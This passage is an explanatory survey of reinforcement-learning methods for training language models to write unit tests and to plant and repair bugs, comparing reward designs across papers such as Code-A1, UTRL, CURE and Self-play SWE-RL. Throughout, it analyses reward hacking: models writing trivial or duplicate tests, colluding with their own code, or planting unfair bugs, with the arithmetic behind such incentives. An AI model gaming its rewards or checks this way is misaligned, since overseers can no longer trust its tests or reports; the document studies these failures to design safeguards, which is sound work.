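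In another version, the test model wrote only the function calls, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The test model learned to find difficult inputs faster, but its accuracy on complete tests fell to 11.18 per cent, below where it had started. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of a worker who is paid for only one of two tasks. The code model's average score on three programming benchmarks was only slightly lower, at 56.59 per cent compared with 56.95 per cent under the full method. Predicting outputs therefore matters if the aim is a model that can write tests by itself, but much less if the tests are only used to train another model to write code.

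The paper prints one set of the model's tests from before training and one from after. The programming problem is to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. A candidate program sometimes returned the same three numbers twice, and both the human-written tests and the untrained model's tests missed this. The trained model exposed the fault with a test that used the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of zero.

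The same answer includes a test with the list −4, 2, 2, 2, 2, which is the first list with every number doubled. Because the two calls are not identical, both pass the check for repeats and count as separate failures. A human tester who split one fault into two reports would gain in the same way. Wang and colleagues present the example as evidence of progress, but it also shows that removing exact repeats is a weak safeguard against repetition. One printed example is not enough to tell how often the model did this.

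### Paying for a set of tests or for one test

UTRL, described in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025), gives a model less reason to repeat a test. It also trains a test model and a code model in turn, but the main part of the test model's reward is the share of programs that fail *at least one* valid test. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes five tests. The reference solution passes three, and the scoring program ignores the other two. Of six sampled programs, four fail at least one of the three valid tests, so this part of the reward is 4/6, or 0.67. Another test that caught only the same four programs would add nothing to it.

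The second part of UTRL's reward is for validity:

validity = (valid tests) / (the larger of the number of tests and a set minimum)

Without the minimum number of tests, a model could score 1 for validity by writing one trivial test. If the minimum is ten, that single test scores 0.1. The model can still get full marks for validity by writing ten trivial tests, so the first part of the reward is needed to encourage harder ones.

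UTRL's first reward depends heavily on the code model's mistakes. By the end of the first round of training, the test model was catching 62.6 per cent of the programs. Lee and colleagues then trained the code model against these tests, and the same test model's reward dropped to 0.375 because the code had improved. Further training raised the reward to 0.447, and a third round brought no notable improvement. Kaner objected to ranking human testers by their bug counts because those counts also depend on the quality of the code.

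The reward changes with the quality of the code, so Lee and colleagues evaluated the tests separately. They generated 32 programs for each of 945 problems and selected the one that passed the most tests. The selected program was correct 9.8 per cent of the time with tests from the original 4-billion-parameter model, 14.9 per cent with tests from the same model after UTRL training, and 20.3 per cent with the benchmark's own tests. A model that had learned only to collect rewards would probably not have improved on this measure.

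*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write one test at a time. The model earns credit if the test's expected output is right, and only then can it earn further credit if the faulty program fails the test. There is also a small reward for using the required answer format. A test with a wrong expected output therefore earns at most the small format reward, whereas UTRL can reward a set that includes invalid tests as long as a valid one catches the faulty programs.

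Li and colleagues also tried other rewards, including one for inputs that exposed the fault, even if the expected output was wrong.

| What the reward paid for | Expected output right | Input exposes the fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs and exposing inputs, separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only tests with both | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All components together | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

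When the reward treated finding inputs that expose a fault and predicting the correct output as separate goals, the model found many more such inputs but got many more outputs wrong. Nearly a third of all its tests had an input that would have caught the fault but a wrong expected output, compared with about 18 per cent when the reward was for both goals together. The proportion of usable tests stayed at about 30 per cent whichever reward was used, so changing the reward did not make the model a better tester.

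Li and colleagues had more success when they trained the test model on harder examples, which were faulty programs that passed its latest test. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of usable tests from 34.0 to 37.0 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo without special training. When they allowed 30 attempts to find each such program instead of ten, the model found slightly more inputs that exposed faults, but the accuracy of its expected outputs fell from 74.1 to 70.7 per cent.

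### Teaching validity first

A reward given only when a test states the right output and makes the code fail may be too hard to earn at the start of training. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a small model trained this way from the outset received almost no reward for a long time, because it had few successes to learn from.

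Xu and colleagues' method, TCS, begins by giving one point for any test that the reference solution passes, unless the test is an exact copy of an example in the question. Once about three quarters of the model's tests are valid, a test must also make a faulty program fail to earn the point. The smaller of their two models took 200 training steps to reach this second stage, and the larger took 40. The first stage alone brought only modest improvements when they used the tests to choose between programs, because a valid test can be so easy that correct and faulty programs both pass it.

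In the second stage, the model cannot gain reward by giving up validity for difficulty, whereas it can under Code-A1's weighted sum. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend treating correctness as this kind of condition when training models to generate tests, in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of rewards for programming models. TCS's results suggest that the condition works better once the model can already write valid tests.

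### Invalid tests and unfair tests

Checking against a reference solution matters because models often write invalid tests without it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined sets of tests that accept wrong software repairs. Models wrote extra tests to block those repairs, but 61.9 per cent of the extra tests failed on the correct repair too. The audit accepted a new test only if the correct repair passed it and the wrong one failed it. With that rule, it found a working test for 290 of 324 confirmed wrong repairs in one collection. The audit did not establish that a reward had caused models to write invalid tests.

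A reference solution cannot identify every bad test, because a test can agree with the reference and still be wrong, as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation*. They give the example of a sorting function whose specification doesn't say how to order tied items. A test that demands one particular order rejects correct programs that order them differently, but the reference solution passes because it happens to use the order the test demands.

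Code-A1's printed example includes such a test, written by the trained model. It passes only if two sets of three numbers appear in a particular order, though the question does not specify one. A correct program that listed the sets the other way round would fail. Code-A1 would reward the test model for that failure and train the code model to copy the order the reference solution happens to use. The human-written tests for this question have the same defect, so training did not create it. UTRL, ATGen and TCS also rely on agreement with a reference solution and are open to the same problem.

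Comparing the outputs of several correct programs would help catch unfair tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a model writes a program that generates test inputs, and the researchers keep the inputs only if at least two verified human solutions agree on every output. If the solutions break ties differently, their outputs differ, so the researchers discard the unfair test. Two programmers may still share the same habit, so this check reduces the risk of unfair tests but doesn't eliminate it.

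This method also never asks the model for an expected output, so the model can't supply a wrong one. Code-A1's test model lost some of its ability to write complete tests when it stopped predicting outputs, but this matters less here because the aim is to train models to write faster code.

### Gaming that happened and gaming that designers feared

These papers often describe safeguards against "reward hacking", the usual term for raising a reward without doing the intended job. A safeguard shows that the designers were worried about reward hacking, which is weaker evidence than an observed case of a model doing it.

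Code-A1's trivial tests at α = 1 are a clear observed case. Another comes from a related problem, in which one model writes practice tasks for another, the solver. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to write tasks that the solver could complete in one to three of eight attempts. A fast predictor scored each new task during training. The task writer learned to earn high scores, but many of its tasks were variations on one theme.

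The researchers then collected tasks that the predictor had wrongly scored as useful and trained the model to avoid others like them. This correction returned variety to about its original level but lost some of the gain in usefulness. The paper's measure of usefulness was 0.10 before training, 0.20 for the model that produced repetitive tasks, and 0.15 with the correction. The researchers ran each corrected version only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

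| Behaviour | Evidence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing easy tests when only validity pays | Observed in Code-A1 | Rewarding failures as well |
| Writing many versions of one task | Observed in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* | Training against the predictor's mistakes |
| Expecting wrong outputs so that correct code fails | Anticipated | A reference solution, in all four test-writing methods |
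| Writing a single trivial test | Anticipated | UTRL's minimum and Code-A1's fixed five |
| Copying the question's example tests | Anticipated | No reward for exact copies, in TCS |

Xu and colleagues write that a reward that ignores validity invites reward hacking, and the simple example with 999 makes this plausible. They also had their model write only one test at a time, partly because they thought it could game a reward based on the number or percentage of correct tests. Neither statement describes an experiment in which a model did so. Safeguards that work would keep this behaviour out of the results, so its absence cannot show whether a model would have tried it.

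ATGen's separate rewards are harder to classify. The model produced more wrong outputs when it could earn credit for an input that exposed a bug even if its output was wrong, but it still lost credit for each mistake. It may have been attempting harder inputs rather than exploiting the reward, as the models in the UTGen experiment did without any reward. The measured rates don't show whether the model neglected its outputs or found them too difficult to get right.

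### Models that write criticism

Before these experiments, OpenAI had trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code and describe them in words. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) explains how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The contractors knew of at least one real bug in each program, much as a researcher who creates a mutant knows what a good test should catch.

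The paper compares two possible critiques of the same program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other raises two quibbles. Each contains two comments, so a reward based on the number of comments would be the same for both. OpenAI asked the contractors to prefer accurate, thorough and concise critiques and to mark down trivial complaints.

Longer critiques were still more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints, which human testers also report when they have to meet a bug quota. The reward may not have encouraged padding, because a longer critique has more room for mistakes of every kind. But invented bugs make the critic harder to supervise than a test-writing model, because a person had to read each critique to check whether the bug was real, whereas a computer can compare a test's expected output with a reference solution.

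## When one model writes both the code and the tests

In Code-A1 and UTRL, one model wrote code and a second model tested it. In self-play, a single model does both jobs, and training adjusts the same weights after each one. The idea comes from games. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In those games, one side's win is the other's loss, so the two sides together gain nothing from an easy game.

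Wang and colleagues used separate models to write the code and the tests in Code-A1 to prevent self-collusion. They argue that a single model that could see its own code would write trivial tests, because the reward for code that passes would make up for the penalty for weak testing.

### Adding up the two rewards

Code-A1's own formulas show where the temptation would come from. Take a question with no stored failures. Let P be the share of the tests that the code passes. With V for validity and α for its weight, as before, the rewards are

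code reward = P

test reward = α × V + (1 − α) × (1 − P)

total = (1 − α) + α × V + α × P

The total rises with P whenever α is above zero, so anyone who collects both rewards gains from easy tests. The table shows the effect when α is 0.5 and every test is valid.

| | Hard tests, P = 0.4 | Easy tests, P = 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reward | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
| Test reward | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
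| Total | 1.20 | 1.45 | +0.25 |

A separate tester would lose 0.25 by switching to the easy tests. The same arithmetic explains why a tester and developer can gain together by hiding a bug, because a failure pays the tester less than it costs the developer. Once a question has stored failures, new tests change the total half as much, but in the same direction.

Setting α to zero would remove it, but doing so left Code-A1's tests unreliable. Multiplying the code reward by (1 − α) would also remove it, because P would then cancel out of the total, but Wang and colleagues do not report trying that.

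### Does training raise the total?

The argument assumes that training pushes up the sum of the two rewards. The usual procedure, which Wang and colleagues also used for their self-play baseline, never calculates that sum. For each question, the model writes eight sets of tests, and training makes the sets whose test rewards are above the average for the eight more probable, regardless of the points the code earned. If two sets are equally valid and the code passes one of them more often, that set scores lower and becomes less probable, even though the same model wrote the code.

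Sharing one set of internal numbers therefore produces the incentive in the table only if the procedure also credits each set of tests with the code's points, for instance by scoring a program and its tests as one piece of work.

A comment in the code, such as "only positive inputs matter", could also raise the code's reward, because it might steer a tester that reads it towards safe inputs. But this could happen with two separate models too, and in both cases the tester's own reward would fall if it followed the comment. Code-A1's reward for valid tests also favours easy ones, whichever model wrote the code.

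### The comparison that Code-A1 left out

Whether self-collusion happens therefore has to be tested by experiment, and Code-A1 does not test it. Wang and colleagues trained a single model as a baseline, but to prevent collusion they showed it only the question when it wrote tests. They report no run without that precaution in either the main results or the appendices. To support their claim about self-collusion, they cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, which examined models that tamper with their own rewards and did not involve self-play between code and tests.

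The results for the smallest model allow a partial check. In each cell below, the first number is the average score on three programming benchmarks, and the second is the combined score for tests.

| | Tester cannot see the code | Tester can see the code |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 55.88 and 6.76 | No run |
| Two models | 55.00 and 5.59 | 56.95 and 7.14 |

The two cells in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, bottom right and top left, differ in both the number of models and whether the tester could see the code. When the tester could not see the code, one model did slightly better than two on both measures. Seeing the code improved both measures when there were two models. In these figures, the advantage comes from seeing the code, and separating the models did not help by itself.

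The differences are about a point or two, and the paper reports no repeated training runs to show how much of this is due to chance. The one-model version also ran every program against every set of tests, so the rows differ in more than the number of models. At 7 billion parameters, the gap between the baseline and the full method was even smaller, at 70.39 against 70.72 for code and 19.52 against 19.74 for tests.

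To fill the empty cell, which is the important one, someone would have to add the candidate program to the baseline's prompt and track the mutation score during training. If the mutation score fell while the code reward rose, that would be evidence of self-collusion, at least if the same thing did not happen with two models.

### Paying the code only for outside tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that trains one model to write both code and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the problem also comes with a few trusted tests. A program earns a point for each trusted test it passes and nothing for passing the model's own tests. The model therefore cannot raise its reward for code by writing easy tests.

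CURE treats a program as right if it passes all the trusted tests, and pays for the model's tests as follows:

- if every right program passes the test, it earns one point for each wrong program that fails it;
- if any right program fails the test, it loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

Suppose six of the 16 programs are right and ten wrong. If all six right programs pass a test and three wrong ones fail it, the test earns 3. If one right program fails a test and four wrong ones pass it, the test earns −4. A trivial test that every program passes earns 0, and so does the test that expects 999, which every program fails.

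Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that a simpler reward, one point whenever all the right programs pass, would encourage permissive tests. When they trained a self-play system with it for 100 steps, wrong programs passed valid tests 42.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent under the full reward. The simpler reward gave no credit for catching a wrong program, which is enough to explain this mild drift towards easier tests without collusion.

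Under the full reward, the share of the model's tests that were valid rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points across the two main model sizes. Some of that rise could come from the model choosing easier inputs, but the tests also became more useful. When the model used its own tests to pick the best of 16 programs, the accuracy of its picks rose by 9 points, while the accuracy of single attempts at the code rose by 5.3 points.

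CURE's model wrote its tests from the problem description, so this experiment does not fill the empty cell either. Wang and colleagues report that Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter model beat CURE's 14-billion-parameter model, 70.72 to 68.05, and take this as a sign that two models learn more efficiently than one. They acknowledge that the two methods started from different models. Code-A1's starting model scored 68.35 before any of this training, which was already higher than CURE's 68.05.

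### When code and tests only have to agree

*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used no trusted tests in training. Its method, Sol-Ver, had Llama 3.1 8B write roughly 103,000 programming problems, then programs and tests for them. When a program passed all the tests for its problem, the model trained on both the program and the tests as good examples.

Agreement between a model's code and its own tests is weak evidence that the code is correct, because both can contain the same mistake. Lin and colleagues noticed that if every test expects True, a function can pass them all by always returning True. They therefore chose tests that had varied outputs and together ran as many branches of the program as possible. They also settled each expected output by a vote, much as in UTGen.

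With these safeguards, the tests did not become trivial. Over three rounds, the share of known faulty programs that passed the model's tests fell from 12.75 to 9.60 per cent on one benchmark and from 20.76 to 18.63 per cent on another. In one test, for a function that converts seconds to whole minutes, the input was 3,781 seconds. The model gave the expected output as 3 after the first round, 61 after the second and 63, the right answer, after the third.

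In the first round, only 45 per cent of problems produced a program that passed all its tests. Lin and colleagues doubled the number of training examples by also accepting programs that passed only some of their tests, but the trained model then solved 36.0 per cent of one benchmark's problems rather than 40.8 per cent.

*BACE* (2026) describes how programs and tests can come to agree on the same error when a system evolves populations of both together. A faulty test rejects good programs, and the programs that survive share its fault and lend support to similar tests. The remedy is a set of "anchor" tests that every program must also pass. The paper argues that wrong programs and wrong tests seldom agree anyway, because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. That holds for random errors, but the argument is weaker when one model writes both, because it may misread a question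 the same way twice.

### Models that plant bugs for themselves

Damon's colleagues planted bugs to collect a bonus. Several research groups now have models plant bugs, because training a model to fix bugs takes many examples with good tests, and real ones are scarce.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues trained one 32-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs and to repair them. When planting a bug, the model damages a working program and then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. When repairing one, it sees the original versions of those tests and has to make them pass. A series of checks rejects fake bugs. The damage must make passing tests fail, and undoing the change to any one file must make at least one failing test pass, so that every changed file contributes to the bug. Before grading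 a repair, the system restores the original test files in case the model has altered them.

Let s be the share of repair attempts that succeed. The planter earns −1 if the bug fails the checks, −0.8 if all the attempts succeed or none does, and otherwise

planter's reward = 1 − 1.8 × s

The bug that earns the most for planting it is therefore one that the repairer fixes only occasionally. Each repair attempt earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, which averages 2s − 1, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. Wei and colleagues point out that the two roles have opposing incentives. But the two rewards add up to 0.2 × s, which is highest, at 0.2, when every repair succeeds, so a model that maximised the sum would plant bugs it could always fix.

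Something like this did happen. When the prompt simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. But the prompt explains this better than the reward does, because under the same reward, a model told to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements planted harder bugs. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the bug-planting model only for passing the checks, regardless of difficulty, the results barely changed. They suspect that the model learned very little from a single noisy success rate.

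With the better prompts, the model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks of real software problems and outperformed a version trained on tasks and tests that people had prepared.

Wei and colleagues worry more about unfair bugs than easy ones. With eight attempts per bug, the planter's expected reward peaks when about one repair in five succeeds. A sufficiently capable planter could write a test that passes at random a fifth of the time, or add a random failure to the program and scramble the code so that nobody could find it. It would then receive the maximum expected reward indefinitely while the repairer learned nothing. It could also keep producing longer versions of one kind of puzzle. These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues did not observe them. They recommend starting from many real programs and stopping self-play before such tricks emerge.

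### Bugs that nobody would write

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had a model plant bugs in correct programs and try to repair them. The model could edit a program in any way, and it earned the most reward for bugs that it repaired some of the time. Its bugs became harder but less like real ones. Its repairs of realistic bugs improved at first and then got worse, and the decline was largest for bugs that people had written or edited.

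Choi and colleagues corrected this with 900 reference bugs. People made a quarter of them and edited another quarter, and the rest were mistakes by language models. The researchers mixed these bugs into the repair practice and gave the planter extra reward for planting bugs that resembled them.

| Training | Average share of bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with reference bugs in the practice | 29.5% |
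| Self-play with the reward for resemblance | 30.9% |
| Both | 36.1% |

Most of the improvement was on bugs written by language models. On bugs written by people, the full method repaired 65.0 per cent and plain self-play 63.7 per cent, a difference of about two bugs out of 127. With a reference set of only human bugs, the repair rate on these was 67.5 per cent, so the planter drifts towards the kinds of bug in the set it is anchored to. Choi and colleagues found that anchoring also helped when the planter and repairer were separate models, which suggests that sharing a model was not the main cause of the drift.

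The main problem in *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) was also that the bugs were too hard. The planter and repairer began as copies of one model. In a trial, the repairer made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and succeeded on three. This kind of training depends on differences between attempts, so those 50 bugs were useless for training the repairer. If the two models had colluded, most of the bugs would have been easy.

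Their remedy is to add a stronger model, the teacher, which stays unchanged during training. When the teacher can repair a bug that the student cannot, the student studies the repair. On one of the benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used, this raised the student's score from 27.7 to 31.7 per cent, compared with 29.1 per cent for self-play alone. The method is limited by the teacher's own ability. The teacher failed all four attempts on 30 of the 47 hardest bugs, so the student had no repairs to study for those.

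### Are two copies independent?

Using separate models ensures that neither receives the other's reward, but the two can still have the same blind spots, and Code-A1's coder and tester started as copies of the same model. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a coder mishandles empty lists on 20 and a tester omits the empty-list test on 30. If the two lapses are unrelated, the bug goes undetected on about six questions. If the tester omits the test wherever the coder makes the mistake, the bug goes undetected on all 20. A reference solution corrects wrong expected outputs, but it doesn't add inputs that the tester left out.

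Evidence is mixed on how often copies of a model make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model, without extra training, choose among 16 of its own programs by running tests it had written without seeing the programs. Its average score rose from 60.84 to 65.13, so the tests caught many errors in the model's own code. Replacing those tests with ones from Code-A1's trained tester added only 0.69 points. But when Lin and colleagues tried something similar with Llama before extra training, the share of problems solved fell from 38.6 to 35.0 per cent.

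A model from another family might miss different bugs when it writes the tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues used a small CURE model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, to test programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its tests picked out a correct program 5.5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o-mini's own tests did. But CURE had trained the model to write tests, so its skill at testing may explain the gain as well as its independence from GPT-4o-mini does.

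### The bugs each safeguard misses

A tester that can't see the code can't write tests designed to let it pass, but it also can't aim tests at the code's weak points. Code-A1's coder and tester both did worse without such targeted tests. Hiding the code also may not make the tester independent of it, according to Liang and colleagues' survey of test generation. If the description of what the program should do was generated from a buggy program, a tester who reads only that description will still treat the bug as correct behavior. Seeing the code does less harm when the tester uses it to choose inputs and gets the expected outputs from somewhere else.

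Trusted tests keep a model from grading its own work, but if they miss a bug, a new test that catches it may go unrewarded. The three-number program in Code-A1 passed all the human-written tests even though it returned repeated sets, so CURE would have counted it as correct. The test that exposed the repeated sets would then have failed a program counted as correct, and could have earned at most zero. The test would have earned credit if it had been checked against a reference solution, but someone has to write that solution first, and new software doesn't have one.

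Some methods judge each test by how many programs pass it. *EvolveCoder* (2026) discards tests that nearly every program passes, to remove trivial ones. It also discards tests that fewer than one program in ten passes, because their expected outputs are probably wrong. On a hard problem, this second rule can discard the best test. If only one program in 20 is right, a valid test that catches the other 19 has a pass rate of 5 per cent, which is below the cutoff.

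*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) replaces tests with a formal verifier, a program that checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Code that violates the specification cannot pass. But the model also proposes the specifications, and a specification can be too weak, just as a test can. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.
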